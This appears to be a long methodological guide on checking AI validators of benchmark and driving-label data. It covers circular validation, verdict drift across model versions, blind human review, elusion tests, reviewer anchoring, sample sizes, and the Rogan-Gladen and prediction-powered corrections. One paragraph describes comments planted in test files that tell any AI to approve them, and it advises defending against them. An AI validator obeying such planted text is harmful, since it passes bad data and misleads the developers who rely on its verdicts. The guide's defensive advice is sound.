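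The same model also did better on the physicians' 50 questions, so its advantage isn't due only to agreement with Gemini. On three other medical test sets, including two later versions of MedCalc-Bench, its lead was only about one point. The recomputed labels seem better, but these figures don't show how much better they are on typical questions.

The benchmark audit by Wang and colleagues also changed rankings. When they removed every SWE-bench Verified task with a major or minor flag, one coding system in the published top 15 rose by eight places and another fell by eight. These moves reflect small differences in score, since less than one percentage point, or at most four tasks, separated fourth place from fifteenth after the removal. The auditor was a Claude model, but there is no clear sign that it favoured systems that used Claude models, since both the system that rose and the one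 that fell did so.

The agent had passed many of the flagged tasks, which is evidence that the auditor wasn't just flagging the tasks the agent failed. This evidence doesn't show whether the auditor also flagged sound tasks that were too hard for the auditor itself.

To test whether the validator is removing hard items rather than bad ones, a developer could have it attempt the items and compare how often it flags those it gets right and those it gets wrong. Some difference is expected, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the stored label is wrong. The developer therefore needs people to answer a sample of both kinds without seeing the label or the validator's verdict. If their answers often match stored labels that the validator rejected, it is removing hard items rather than bad ones.

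Difficult items whose answers are certain, such as scenes from a simulator that records where every vehicle was, also help test the validator. If it flags many of them, it is too weak for the job. Another sign of circularity is that systems related to the validator gain more from the cleaning than others do. That isn't proof, since the original labels might have been biased against those systems.

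The best supported remedy is to have people answer disputed items blind, as in the MedCalc-Bench study. Until someone has reviewed an item, the developer can keep both labels and report the score under each. If the ranking of two systems depends on which labels are used, reviewers should start with the items that cause the difference. When the physicians' answers showed that Gemini had consistently misread a scoring rule, Ye and colleagues also revised its labels for other questions that used the rule, which addresses a kind of error that voting does not correct.

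The same problem can occur when a model selects data for its own training. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering* warns that this tends to select "samples that confirm the current understanding of the model" and counters it by mixing data rather than relying only on what the model selects. A developer could similarly always include a random share of clips that the validator hasn't filtered, provided that people check them before they go into a test.

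### Verdicts that change with the model or the instructions

A validator can give a different verdict when it checks the same item again. Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 items, and its verdict changed on 11 of them (13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 22%). Many of these verdicts were ratings on a scale, where a small change in judgement can move an item to the next level, so yes-or-no verdicts may be more stable. Instability also varies between models. Jev changed about 3% of its verdicts at least once in five runs on one set of answers, and the other decision model changed none in two runs a few minutes apart.

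Replacing the model can have a larger effect. In the realism tests by Wu, Lu and colleagues, GPT-5 rejected the same simulated driving scenarios nearly twice as often as GPT-3.5. No published study seems to follow a validator for labelled driving data through several updates, so it is unclear how much its decisions usually change from one version to the next.

A developer may not know that the model has changed. Most of the model names that Rao and Callison-Burch used had no date or version number, so the supplier could update the model behind them. Some of their runs were eight days apart, and they couldn't rule out that an update had contributed to the differences. They reached DeepSeek's model through a service that passes requests to several providers, and the mix of providers changed between runs.

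The wording of the instructions also affects a validator's accuracy. In Kohli's test, small changes of wording raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to between 72.5% and 72.9%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 69.2%. Overall figures like these can hide much larger changes in individual verdicts. Suppose the old and new versions of a validator each accept 900 of 1,000 clips. If the new version rejects 60 clips that the old one accepted and accepts 60 that the old one rejected, the total stays the same but 12% of the verdicts have changed.

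Validator errors can make a system appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a team tests its driving system in January on all 1,000 clips from the first example and measures a failure rate of 5.8%. In June, after an update, the validator starts to discard 5% of the ordinary clips and half of the rare ones. The team tests a new version of the driving system on the remaining clips and measures a failure rate of 4.1%. The January system would also fail on 4.1% of the June clips, so the new version is no better.

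The simplest remedy is to freeze the test set and use the same clips for both systems, regardless of the current validator's verdicts on them. If the set has to change, the team should run both systems on the old and new sets. The team should also save the exact instructions, model version, provider and date with each verdict. If the provider offers a dated version of the model, the team should use it. These steps make changes traceable, although a fixed version can still vary between runs and providers eventually withdraw old models.

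Before adopting a new version of the validator, the team can run it on a few hundred items that people have judged and count how many verdicts change in each direction, with separate counts for rare conditions. Some verdicts would change even without an update, so the team also needs a baseline. Rao and Callison-Burch measured theirs by sending about a tenth of their material to the same models again. If two runs of the old version differ on 5% of items and the new version differs from the old one on 6%, the update has probably changed little. If the new version differs on 20%, someone should look at the changed verdicts before the team uses it to discard anything.

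Test data can also contain text addressed to the validator, such as a comment in a file with an instruction for any AI model to approve the file. The validator's instructions should require it to treat such text only as part of the item it is checking, and the developer should test this with a few planted examples.

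## Setting up human review that catches false validations

Different AI validators make many of the same errors, so people have to check the items the validators accept. But reviewers usually see only the flagged items, while the accepted ones, including every false validation, go straight into the test set.

In the earlier example, the validator accepts 8,900 of 10,000 labelled pairs, including 400 bad ones, and rejects 1,100, of which 600 are bad. If reviewers checked only the rejected pairs and made no mistakes, they would restore 500 good pairs and discard 600 bad ones. The test set would then have 9,400 pairs, and 4.3% of them would still be bad. The validator's recall on bad pairs would appear to be 100% in the developer's records, when it is actually 60%, because nobody would have looked for bad pairs among those it accepted.

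### Partial verification in medical studies

Researchers who study medical tests call this fault partial verification. To measure a scan's accuracy, they need a reference standard, such as a biopsy, that establishes who has the disease. A biopsy is invasive, so doctors mostly perform it on patients with abnormal scans. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out the patients who had no biopsy makes the scan's sensitivity (its recall for the disease) look too high.

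*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. But only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans had a biopsy. If those 40 are typical, about 50 of the 400 have the disease, as do about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans. The scan would then detect about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

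The 40 may not be typical, because doctors probably had some other reason to suspect disease in a patient with a normal scan. In that case, the true sensitivity is higher than 57% by an unknown amount. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing accepted items for review at random, instead of reviewing the ones somebody questioned.

Partial verification is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

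A related fault is checking accepted items with a weaker method than the one used for rejected items. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a blood clot appeared later. Similarly, a developer might give rejected clips to experts and accepted clips to a second AI model. The second model will probably repeat some of the first one's errors, so the first will look more accurate than it is.

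### The elusion test

Lawyers have a simple check for this problem, called an elusion test. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and large companies use software to search millions of files for them. Before ending the search, the lawyers can read a random sample of the documents that the software marked as irrelevant. The share of the sample that is actually relevant is the elusion rate.

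A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss a large share of the relevant documents. Suppose the software sets aside 100,000 documents and 1% of a sample of them is relevant, which suggests that it missed about 1,000. Its recall would be about 90% if it found 9,000 relevant documents, but only about 50% if it found 1,000.

Nobody reads the items that an AI validator accepts. A random sample of 300 from the 8,900 accepted pairs would contain 13 or 14 bad ones on average (4.5%), which suggests about 400 bad pairs among all those accepted. Reviewers confirmed another 600 among the rejected pairs, so the validator caught 600 of about 1,000 bad pairs, giving the correct recall of 60%.

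Reviewing the sample removes only 13 or 14 of the 400 bad pairs. To find most of the rest, the team has to work out why the validator accepted those few, then search for other pairs with the same fault.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every bad pair in the sample, but they will probably miss some, partly because bad pairs are rare there. People miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

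Training doesn't stop people from missing targets more often when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible to this effect, and that drivers are less likely to notice hazards when hazards become rare. Eye-tracking studies suggest one reason is that people who seldom find a target look at fewer objects before they give up (*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*).

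A good validator therefore makes its remaining errors harder for people to find. If reviewers miss 30% of the bad pairs in the sample of 300, the developer will estimate that about 280 remain among the accepted pairs, instead of 400.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses, two people searching together, and adding common targets to help people find rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and telling people whether they had been right. This also led to more false alarms, but in data review a second person can check those fairly easily.

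These experiments mostly tested quick visual searches. Checking a label against a traffic rule is slower and more deliberate, and no one seems to have measured the effect for this kind of work.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Reviewers also miss errors because they have seen the validator's answer. They may stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring) or trust a machine's answer over their own judgement or other evidence (automation bias).

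*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much AI suggestions change people's labels. Crowdworkers marked which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, these majorities agreed with 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, their majorities agreed with between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented the labels.

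GPT-4 looked much better when its labels were compared with those from workers who had seen its suggestions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.79 against those workers' labels and 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers, though GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases. The suggestions didn't save time. Workers took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about the suggestions.

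Themes are open to interpretation, so some of the suggestions may have improved the labels. The effect may also be smaller when there is one right answer. But if a developer shows reviewers the validator's verdicts and they agree with 85% of them, that agreement is very weak evidence that the verdicts are right.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a more factual task in *Bias in the Loop*. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked if the value was correct. People caught 82% of the values with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the values that broke the written rules for a valid value, even though the rules were on every screen.

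Labels that are wrong in another country resemble this last group, because they look fine until someone applies the local rule.

The review form required half of the participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer values, both correct and wrong. Their overall accuracy didn't suffer, but they accepted more wrong values, which makes the requirement a bad choice when the aim is to catch false validations. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

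Those participants weren't experts, but experts are also susceptible. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this alone and then, after a two-week break, did it again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI improved their estimates overall. But in about 7% of the AI-aided judgements, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side of a 25% threshold, and an expert who had been on the right side when working alone ended up on the wrong side too.

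Some of the experts might have changed their answer anyway, since nobody repeated the task without the AI. But the 7% is a share of all AI-aided judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the share must be higher among those where it was wrong. Experts gave the AI more weight when they were under time pressure and less when they had more experience.

### What a reviewer can catch in 0.6 seconds

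Fast review combines several of these problems. *OpenVeil* (Yang and Hostens, 2026) describes a tool that hides people in video recorded for other purposes, such as research on farm animals. One model proposes boxes around anything that might be a person, and a second rejects the boxes that show something else. A reviewer then corrects the result. The tool was first used on 1,173 videos of calves, with 50.8 million frames.

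One of the researchers logged decisions on 3,194 frames in about 2.4 hours. The median time per frame was 0.6 seconds, but the mean was about 2.7 seconds because a few frames took much longer. Of the 6,362 boxes on these frames, the reviewer removed 1,763 and added only 18.

This imbalance has two possible causes. The tool is designed to propose too many boxes, because missing a person is worse than hiding a calf, so it should miss few people. Omissions are also much harder to notice than wrong boxes, because the reviewer has to search the whole frame for a missed person, while a wrong box is already on the screen and one key deletes it.

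The published figures don't show which reason matters more. On a test set of 731 frames, the tool covered all 172 people the reviewer had listed. But the reviewer made that list while looking at the tool's proposals, and the first model had suggested 168 of the 172 boxes. Yang and Hostens acknowledge that the counts leave out anyone whom both the tool and the reviewer missed.

People's eyes rest on about three or four points a second, so a reviewer can look at about two in 0.6 seconds. That is probably enough to see that a box covers a calf, or that someone is standing in the middle of a barn the reviewer has already seen hundreds of times, but hardly enough to find a pair of boots behind a pen wall. Partly hidden people are common in this footage. In another set of 145 people, 42 had only their lower body visible and three had only an arm or a hand visible. Nobody could check a driving label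 at this speed, because reading the traffic rule alone takes longer.

Yang and Hostens also report something close to an elusion test. In a random sample of 300 frames that AI agents had labelled as free of people, the reviewer found one missed person. The agents had labelled about 2,600 frames this way, which suggests around nine missed people in total. The number could be higher, since the reviewer may have missed some too.

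In a stricter test, a second person would get 200 frames without boxes and could play the video before and after each one, since movement often reveals things that are hard to see in a still picture. At 30 seconds per frame, this would take 100 minutes.

The log is another weakness. The reviewer went through 3,004 training frames, but the tool recorded a decision for only 622. The researchers say the other 2,382 needed no change, but there is no record of how long anyone looked at them. A review tool should log every item a person views, including the ones they leave unchanged.

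### A review procedure and what it costs

Suppose a team wants to check the 8,900 labelled pairs that its validator accepted for use in Japan. The estimates below are rough and assume that a reviewer takes three minutes per pair.

1. Draw a random sample and a targeted one. The team picks 300 accepted pairs at random and another 200 from places where errors are likely, such as situations where Japanese and American rules differ, or pairs on which repeated runs of the validator disagreed. Only the random sample can show how common errors are among all the accepted pairs, so the team reports its results separately. Reviewing the 500 pairs takes 25 hours.

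2. Hide the validator's verdict. The team adds 100 rejected pairs and shuffles everything, so that a pair's presence in the batch reveals nothing. File names and folders mustn't reveal the verdict either. In *PremiseCheck* (2026), two people rechecked an AI's labels this way, without seeing them and in different random orders. The extra pairs take five hours. They also make errors less rare in the batch, but this may not help reviewers find errors of other kinds.

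3. Have reviewers work out the answer. This is blind recomputation by people. They see the clip, the place, the date and the official rule, but not the stored label, and choose an action, "none of these" or "cannot tell". A program then compares their answer with the label. Accepting a label is no longer less work than rejecting it, which was the problem with the emissions form. If a simple yes-or-no check would take one minute, this step accounts for 20 of the 30 hours so far.

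4. Insert known errors. The team adds 40 pairs whose labels are certainly wrong in Japan and counts how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers don't see the labels, so the clips should be ones where the wrong answer is tempting, such as a right turn on red at an empty junction. Real false validations from earlier rounds are a good source. Some planted errors turn out to be unusable, so the team prepares 50. At ten minutes each this takes about eight hours, plus two hours of review. Someone also has to remove the planted pairs from the data afterwards.

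5. Use people who know the setting. For Japanese traffic rules this means people who drive there, ideally driving instructors. They need to know whether the question is about the law or about what drivers usually do. They should also look up the rule themselves for about 30 pairs, because a mistake in the supplied rule would mislead every reviewer. This adds about five hours, and instructors cost more per hour than crowdworkers.

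6. Have two people review a share of the pairs. In *PremiseCheck*, the two reviewers gave different labels to 38 of 178 items (21%). Reviewing a fifth of the 640 pairs twice takes a little over six hours. If only one qualified person is available, that person can relabel some old items, as an annotator did with 20 renamed and shuffled ones in *Beyond fabrication* (2026). This reveals careless errors but not a consistent misunderstanding.

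7. Settle disagreements by a written rule. Brunello and colleagues resolved theirs by discussion, which settles the items at hand. It is better if a third person also writes down the reason as a rule, with an example, and the reviewers recheck earlier items that it affects. If a fifth of the double reviews disagree and each case takes ten minutes, this step costs about four and a half hours.

8. Return the causes to the validator's instructions. If eight of the 13 false validations involve railway crossings, the team corrects the instructions on crossings and rechecks every accepted clip that shows one. This is how it can find most of the 400 bad pairs. It then tests the new instructions on pairs that played no part in writing them. The cost is another run of the validator and 15 hours to review 300 new pairs.

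The first seven steps take about 56 hours, while one person would need 445 hours to review all 8,900 accepted pairs once. A team with less time should probably review fewer pairs but keep the steps, though it could drop the second reviewer if the rules are clear.

The planted errors matter because reviewers' performance can be surprisingly poor. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experienced teachers and other experts rate teaching videos, then showed them an AI's ratings after telling them that the AI could be wrong. The researchers had changed 34 of these ratings, but later discarded eight of the changed ratings as unsuitable. The experts caught 44% of the remaining 26 and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct ratings. They caught 55% of the four-point errors on the five-point scale, but only 29% of the two-point errors. A team that plants only obvious errors will therefore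 overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

Planted errors are better for measuring reviewers than for making them more alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting errors in breast screening improved sensitivity no more than having two people examine each case.

Agreement between two reviewers also needs care when errors are rare. Two people who each reject 5% of pairs at random will agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, the measure that *Beyond fabrication* uses, corrects for this:

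κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two reviewers agree on 92% of pairs, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16 (1 is perfect agreement), so they would mostly be rejecting different pairs.

Models can help check labels for consistency once the reviewers have finished. In *Beyond fabrication*, a check with an AI assistant found that four of one annotator's labels broke the written rules, and the annotator corrected them. The assistant should check every label in the same way and cite the rule broken by any label it flags. If it flags only the labels that differ from its own, the reviewers' answers will drift towards the model's.

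### People miss errors too

Human reviewers who catch 44% of planted errors are still worth adding if they catch errors that the model misses, and there is some evidence that they do. Models also find defects that experts have missed.

| Kind of error | Who seems better at catching it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Something left out in a long, repetitive task | Models | In *WhoSaidIt*, people's labels were precise but often incomplete |
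| Files that contradict each other | Models | BenchGuard found defects in tasks that experts had already reviewed |
| A misread traffic scene | People | In *OmniTraffic*, people did better than Gemini 3 Pro |
| Conflicting traffic rules | People who drive | In *DriveCombo*, drivers got nearly every sampled question right, while GPT-5 pro got more than half of the conflicts wrong |

In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people assigned several labels each to more than 10,000 short texts. Measured against a later, more careful review, their precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but their recall was often only about 0.5. A model found some of the labels they had missed. The review concentrated on texts where the people and the model had disagreed, so the people's recall on the whole collection was probably higher.

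Reviewers can miss errors in subjects they don't know well. In *EduPanel*, the narrator of a biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. The AI flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. This is a good reason to match reviewers to items, as Ye and colleagues did when they gave each disputed medical score to a physician who knew that type of score.

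The evidence on combining people and models is mixed, and results depend on how they work together. Experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after Dong and colleagues showed them the AI's unaltered ratings. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when the researchers compared the ratings with a consensus of experts who hadn't seen the AI's ratings. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, since nobody rated the videos a second time without the AI. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites an experiment in which having people edit a model's labels for search results brought no "obvious tangible benefits" over using the model alone.

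It is probably better to have people and the model answer separately, then look at the differences. Annotators in *WhoSaidIt* saw the model's output only after making their own judgement. This keeps the first answer independent and still lets people use the model's output to catch something they overlooked. The team should store both answers and any objection, because people don't always act on their doubts. Experts in *EduPanel* changed their own rating in 21% of the cases where the AI's rating was a planted error, hardly more than the 17% where it was correct.

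Another option is to show reviewers two conflicting AI answers instead of one suggestion, as *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) does to reduce anchoring. This can help with items the models disagree on, but it can't reveal errors that both models make.

As a rough estimate of what independent review is worth, suppose the validator misses 40% of bad pairs and a reviewer who hasn't seen its verdict misses 30%. If their errors are unrelated, only 12% of bad pairs get past both. If the reviewer sees the verdict first and catches only 44% of the validator's errors, as in *EduPanel*, about 22% get past both. These figures apply only to pairs that a person reviews, and real errors are partly related, since fog or an unclear rule makes a pair harder for both the validator and the reviewer to judge.

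## How many items to review and how to correct the figures

After reviewers check a sample, the team has to use their counts to estimate figures for the whole dataset. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 clips, half of which fit the conditions of use, and the validator accepts 90% of the fit clips and 14% of the unfit ones. GPT-4V accepted about the same share of unfit driving images, but a much smaller share of the fit ones.

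| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Unfit | 700 | 4,300 | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,200 | 4,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 5,200 accepted clips, 700 (13.5%) are false validations. This share depends on the data as well as on the validator. If only 10% of the clips fit, the same validator accepts 900 fit clips and 1,260 unfit ones, so 58% of the accepted clips are false validations. If 90% fit, the share falls to 1.7%. When a team searches its home recordings for clips that suit another country, the proportion that fit may be closer to 10%. The team would then underestimate its share of false validations if it relied on a low figure from a dataset where more clips fit.

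### How large a sample

The team can't see the table above. It knows only that the validator accepted 5,200 clips, so it has people check a random 300 of them, which nobody would otherwise look at. Suppose they find 40 false validations, or 13.3%. A different 300 would probably give a slightly different count, so the team also needs an interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many kinds of interval in simulations of small AI tests and recommends the Wilson interval for a share like this one. For a share p found in n items, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

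(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here this gives 9.9% to 17.6%, or between about 520 and 920 of the accepted clips.

If the reviewers find no errors in n random clips, a simpler rule puts the upper 95% limit on the share of bad clips at about 3/n. When a share p of all clips is bad, the chance that n random clips are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three", for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who reported operations without complications. If a sample of 300 clips has no errors, up to 1% of all clips may still be bad. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clips with no errors.

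| Errors in 300 clips | 95% range for all accepted clips | Bad clips among 5,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.0% | up to 52 |
| 3 | 0.3% to 2.9% | 18 to 151 |
| 40 | 9.9% to 17.6% | 517 to 918 |

The rule is too cautious if the sample is a large part of the dataset. If the team checked 3,000 of the 5,200 clips and found no bad ones, it could be 95% confident that no more than three of the others were bad.

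Two common problems make the true limit higher than 3/n. First, reviewers miss some errors. If they catch only 70% of them and find none in 300 clips, up to 1.4% of clips could still be bad. Second, clips from the same drive tend to share faults. If the sample has 30 clips from each of ten drives, and errors within a drive have a correlation of 0.1, the standard formula makes it equivalent to 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1), or about 77 independent clips. This alone raises the limit from 1% to about 4%, so it is better to take a few clips from each of many drives.

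A team that wants to show that fewer than 1% of its clips are bad should also consider how often a good dataset would fail the test. If 0.5% of the clips are bad, a random sample of 300 will contain at least one bad clip 78% of the time, and so fail a test that allows no errors. With a larger sample, the team can allow a few errors and still reject bad datasets just as often.

| Clips checked | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if 1% are bad | Chance of passing if 0.5% are bad |
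|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 4% | 79% |

Before reviewing any clips, the team has to choose the sample size and the number of errors it will allow. If it keeps drawing new samples of 300 until one contains no bad clips, a dataset with 1% bad clips has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

### Sampling rare conditions separately

A random sample of 300 clips may contain only two or three of a rare condition. If it has three clips of fog at night and all three are good, the upper limit on the share of bad clips for that condition is 63%, because if 63% were bad, three random clips would still all be good 5% of the time. To avoid this, the team can divide the accepted clips into groups, or strata, and take a separate random sample from each.

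| Accepted clips | Total | Bad | In a random 300 | In a stratified 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daytime | 4,000 | 400 (10%) | about 231 | 100 |
| Rain, or a clear night | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | about 58 | 100 |
| Fog at night | 200 | 100 (50%) | about 12 | 100 |

With 12 foggy clips, six of them bad, the 95% interval for the share of foggy clips that are bad runs from 25% to 75%. With 100 clips, 50 of them bad, it runs from 40% to 60%. However, the overall figure becomes less precise, with a margin of about 4.8 percentage points instead of 3.9, because fewer of the checks go to the largest group.

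The team must weight the results by the size of each group. The weighted error rate is (4,000 × 10% + 1,000 × 20% + 200 × 50%) / 5,200, or 13.5%. Adding up the errors without weighting gives 80 in 300, or 27%, which is about twice as high.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers drug safety monitoring, notes that the rule of three also works within subgroups. About 60 clean clips put the limit for a group at 5%. If a group has fewer than 60 clips, it is easiest to check them all. The same source warns that when nobody has observed an event, the rule can suggest a rate higher than the real one. A high limit for a small group may therefore mean only that the team hasn't checked enough clips.

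### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The team will also want to know how often the validator wrongly rejects clips that fit, so people check a random 100 of the 4,800 rejected clips. Suppose ten of them fit. The team checked a larger share of the accepted clips than of the rejected ones, so it has to scale each sample up to its full group, as in the earlier medical scan example. About 4,507 accepted clips and about 480 rejected ones therefore fit, which means the validator accepts about 90% of the clips that fit and 14% of those that don't. Without scaling, the figures would be 96% and 31%.

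With these two rates, the team can estimate how many clips fit in another batch from the validator's verdicts alone. Let θ be the share of clips that fit, p the share the validator accepts, a its acceptance rate for fit clips and b its acceptance rate for unfit ones. The accepted clips are a mixture of both kinds:

p = aθ + b(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

For the original batch this is (0.52 − 0.14) / (0.90 − 0.14) = 0.50, as it should be. Suppose the validator accepts 30% of a second batch. The formula gives 0.16 / 0.76, so only about 21% of that batch fits. The validator wrongly accepts 0.14 × 0.79, or 11%, of the batch, which is 37% of everything it accepted. Without any further review, the team has learned that the second batch is much worse, as long as the validator's error rates are the same as before.

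Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease. In the first batch, the uncorrected 52% is close to the true 50% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models and shows that the uncorrected share is too high when the true share is below a certain point and too low when it is above that point. For this validator, the point is a true share of 58% of clips that fit.

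The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the error rates are estimates too. If n is the number of clips the validator judged, and people checked m₁ fit clips and m₀ unfit ones to measure its error rates, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀] / (a − b)²

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of this uncertainty came from the test's false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. A team with few fit clips has the same problem, so it should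 measure the validator's error rates on many unfit clips. If only 10% of the clips fit, a rule derived by Lee and colleagues gives a ratio of about four unfit clips to every fit one.

### When the correction fails

Correcting with error rates measured in another setting can give a worse result than not correcting at all. Suppose the validator accepts 90% of fit clips from both America and Japan, but accepts 14% of unfit American clips and 25% of unfit Japanese ones because it is less reliable on the rules there. In a Japanese batch where half the clips fit, it accepts 57.5%. Using the American rates, the formula estimates that 57% of the clips fit and that about 10% of the accepted clips are false validations. The true figures are 50% and 22%.

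Comparisons are even more prone to error. Suppose 60% of one supplier's clips fit and 55% of another's, but the validator accepts 14% of the first supplier's unfit clips and 30% of the second's. If the team uses the first supplier's error rates to correct both figures, it gets 60% and 64% and picks the worse supplier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which AI judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. One judge barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones for the first model, but did much better for the second. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before deciding whether one set is enough.

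The correction is also unreliable if the validator is barely better than chance. The formula divides by a − b, the difference between the two acceptance rates, so a small difference magnifies any error in the other figures. If the two rates are equal, the validator's verdicts contain no information about how many clips fit.

Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer. If the example validator accepted 10% of a batch, the estimate would be below zero, because it should accept 14% even if no items fit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction on 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable if the estimate is slightly negative. A clearly negative estimate suggests the error rates are wrong for this batch, and the team should measure them again.

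*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an AI judge looked for defects in the conversations of agents that handle transactions. The judge reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23, and the correction couldn't recover any of them. The study also reports a mismatch of units. It measured the share of defect patterns the judge caught, but the formula requires the share of defective conversation turns. A driving team would make the same mistake if it used the validator's error rate per question to correct a count of whole clips.

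### Prediction-powered inference

If people can check a random sample of the batch itself, there is usually a better method. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the AI's figure for all the clips and corrects it by the average difference between people and the AI in the sample:

estimate = AI's share for the unchecked clips + (people's share in the sample − AI's share in the sample)

Suppose people check 200 clips drawn at random from all 10,000, both accepted and rejected, and find that 101 (50.5%) fit. The validator had accepted 106 of the 200 (53%), including 15 that don't fit, and had rejected ten that do. It accepted 52% of the other 9,800. The corrected estimate of the share that fit is 52% + (50.5% − 53%) = 49.5%, with a margin of about five percentage points. People's verdicts alone would give 50.5%, with a margin of about seven points.

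A refinement called PPI++ gives the AI less weight if it is less accurate:

estimate = people's share in the sample + λ × (AI's share for the unchecked clips − AI's share in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI. The best value in this example is about 0.75, which gives an estimate of 49.7%.

The next table compares the methods when people have checked 200 random clips out of 10,000 and half of the clips fit. The weaker validator accepts 60% of fit clips and 40% of unfit ones. The 95% margins come from the methods' variance formulas.

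| Method | Margin with the example validator | Margin with the weaker validator |
|---|---|---|
| People's verdicts only | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.1 | ±34 |
| PPI | ±4.9 | ±8.8 |
| PPI++ | ±4.6 | ±6.8 |

With the weaker validator, ignoring the AI is much better than using Rogan-Gladen. PPI++ does no harm there, but it hardly helps.

The team can get most of this benefit more easily by estimating the share of accepted clips that fit and the share of rejected clips that fit, multiplying each share by the number of clips with that verdict, and adding the results. With the samples of 300 and 100 from earlier, this gives 4,507 + 480 = 4,987 clips, or about 50% of the 10,000. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this kind of calculation is as precise as PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts and a large random sample.

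PPI assumes that the sample comes from the batch it corrects. Suppose the team reuses the first batch's correction of −2 points on a new batch where only 10% of clips fit. The validator accepts 21.6% of the new batch, so PPI gives 19.6%, almost twice the true share. Rogan-Gladen gives 10%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it remains valid when the share of good items changes, provided the validator's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change if the new batch has more light fog, for example, which validators often miss. PPI++ on a fresh random sample from the new batch is the safer choice, and Rogan-Gladen is useful for a rough estimate before anyone has checked that batch.

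### Results with language-model judges

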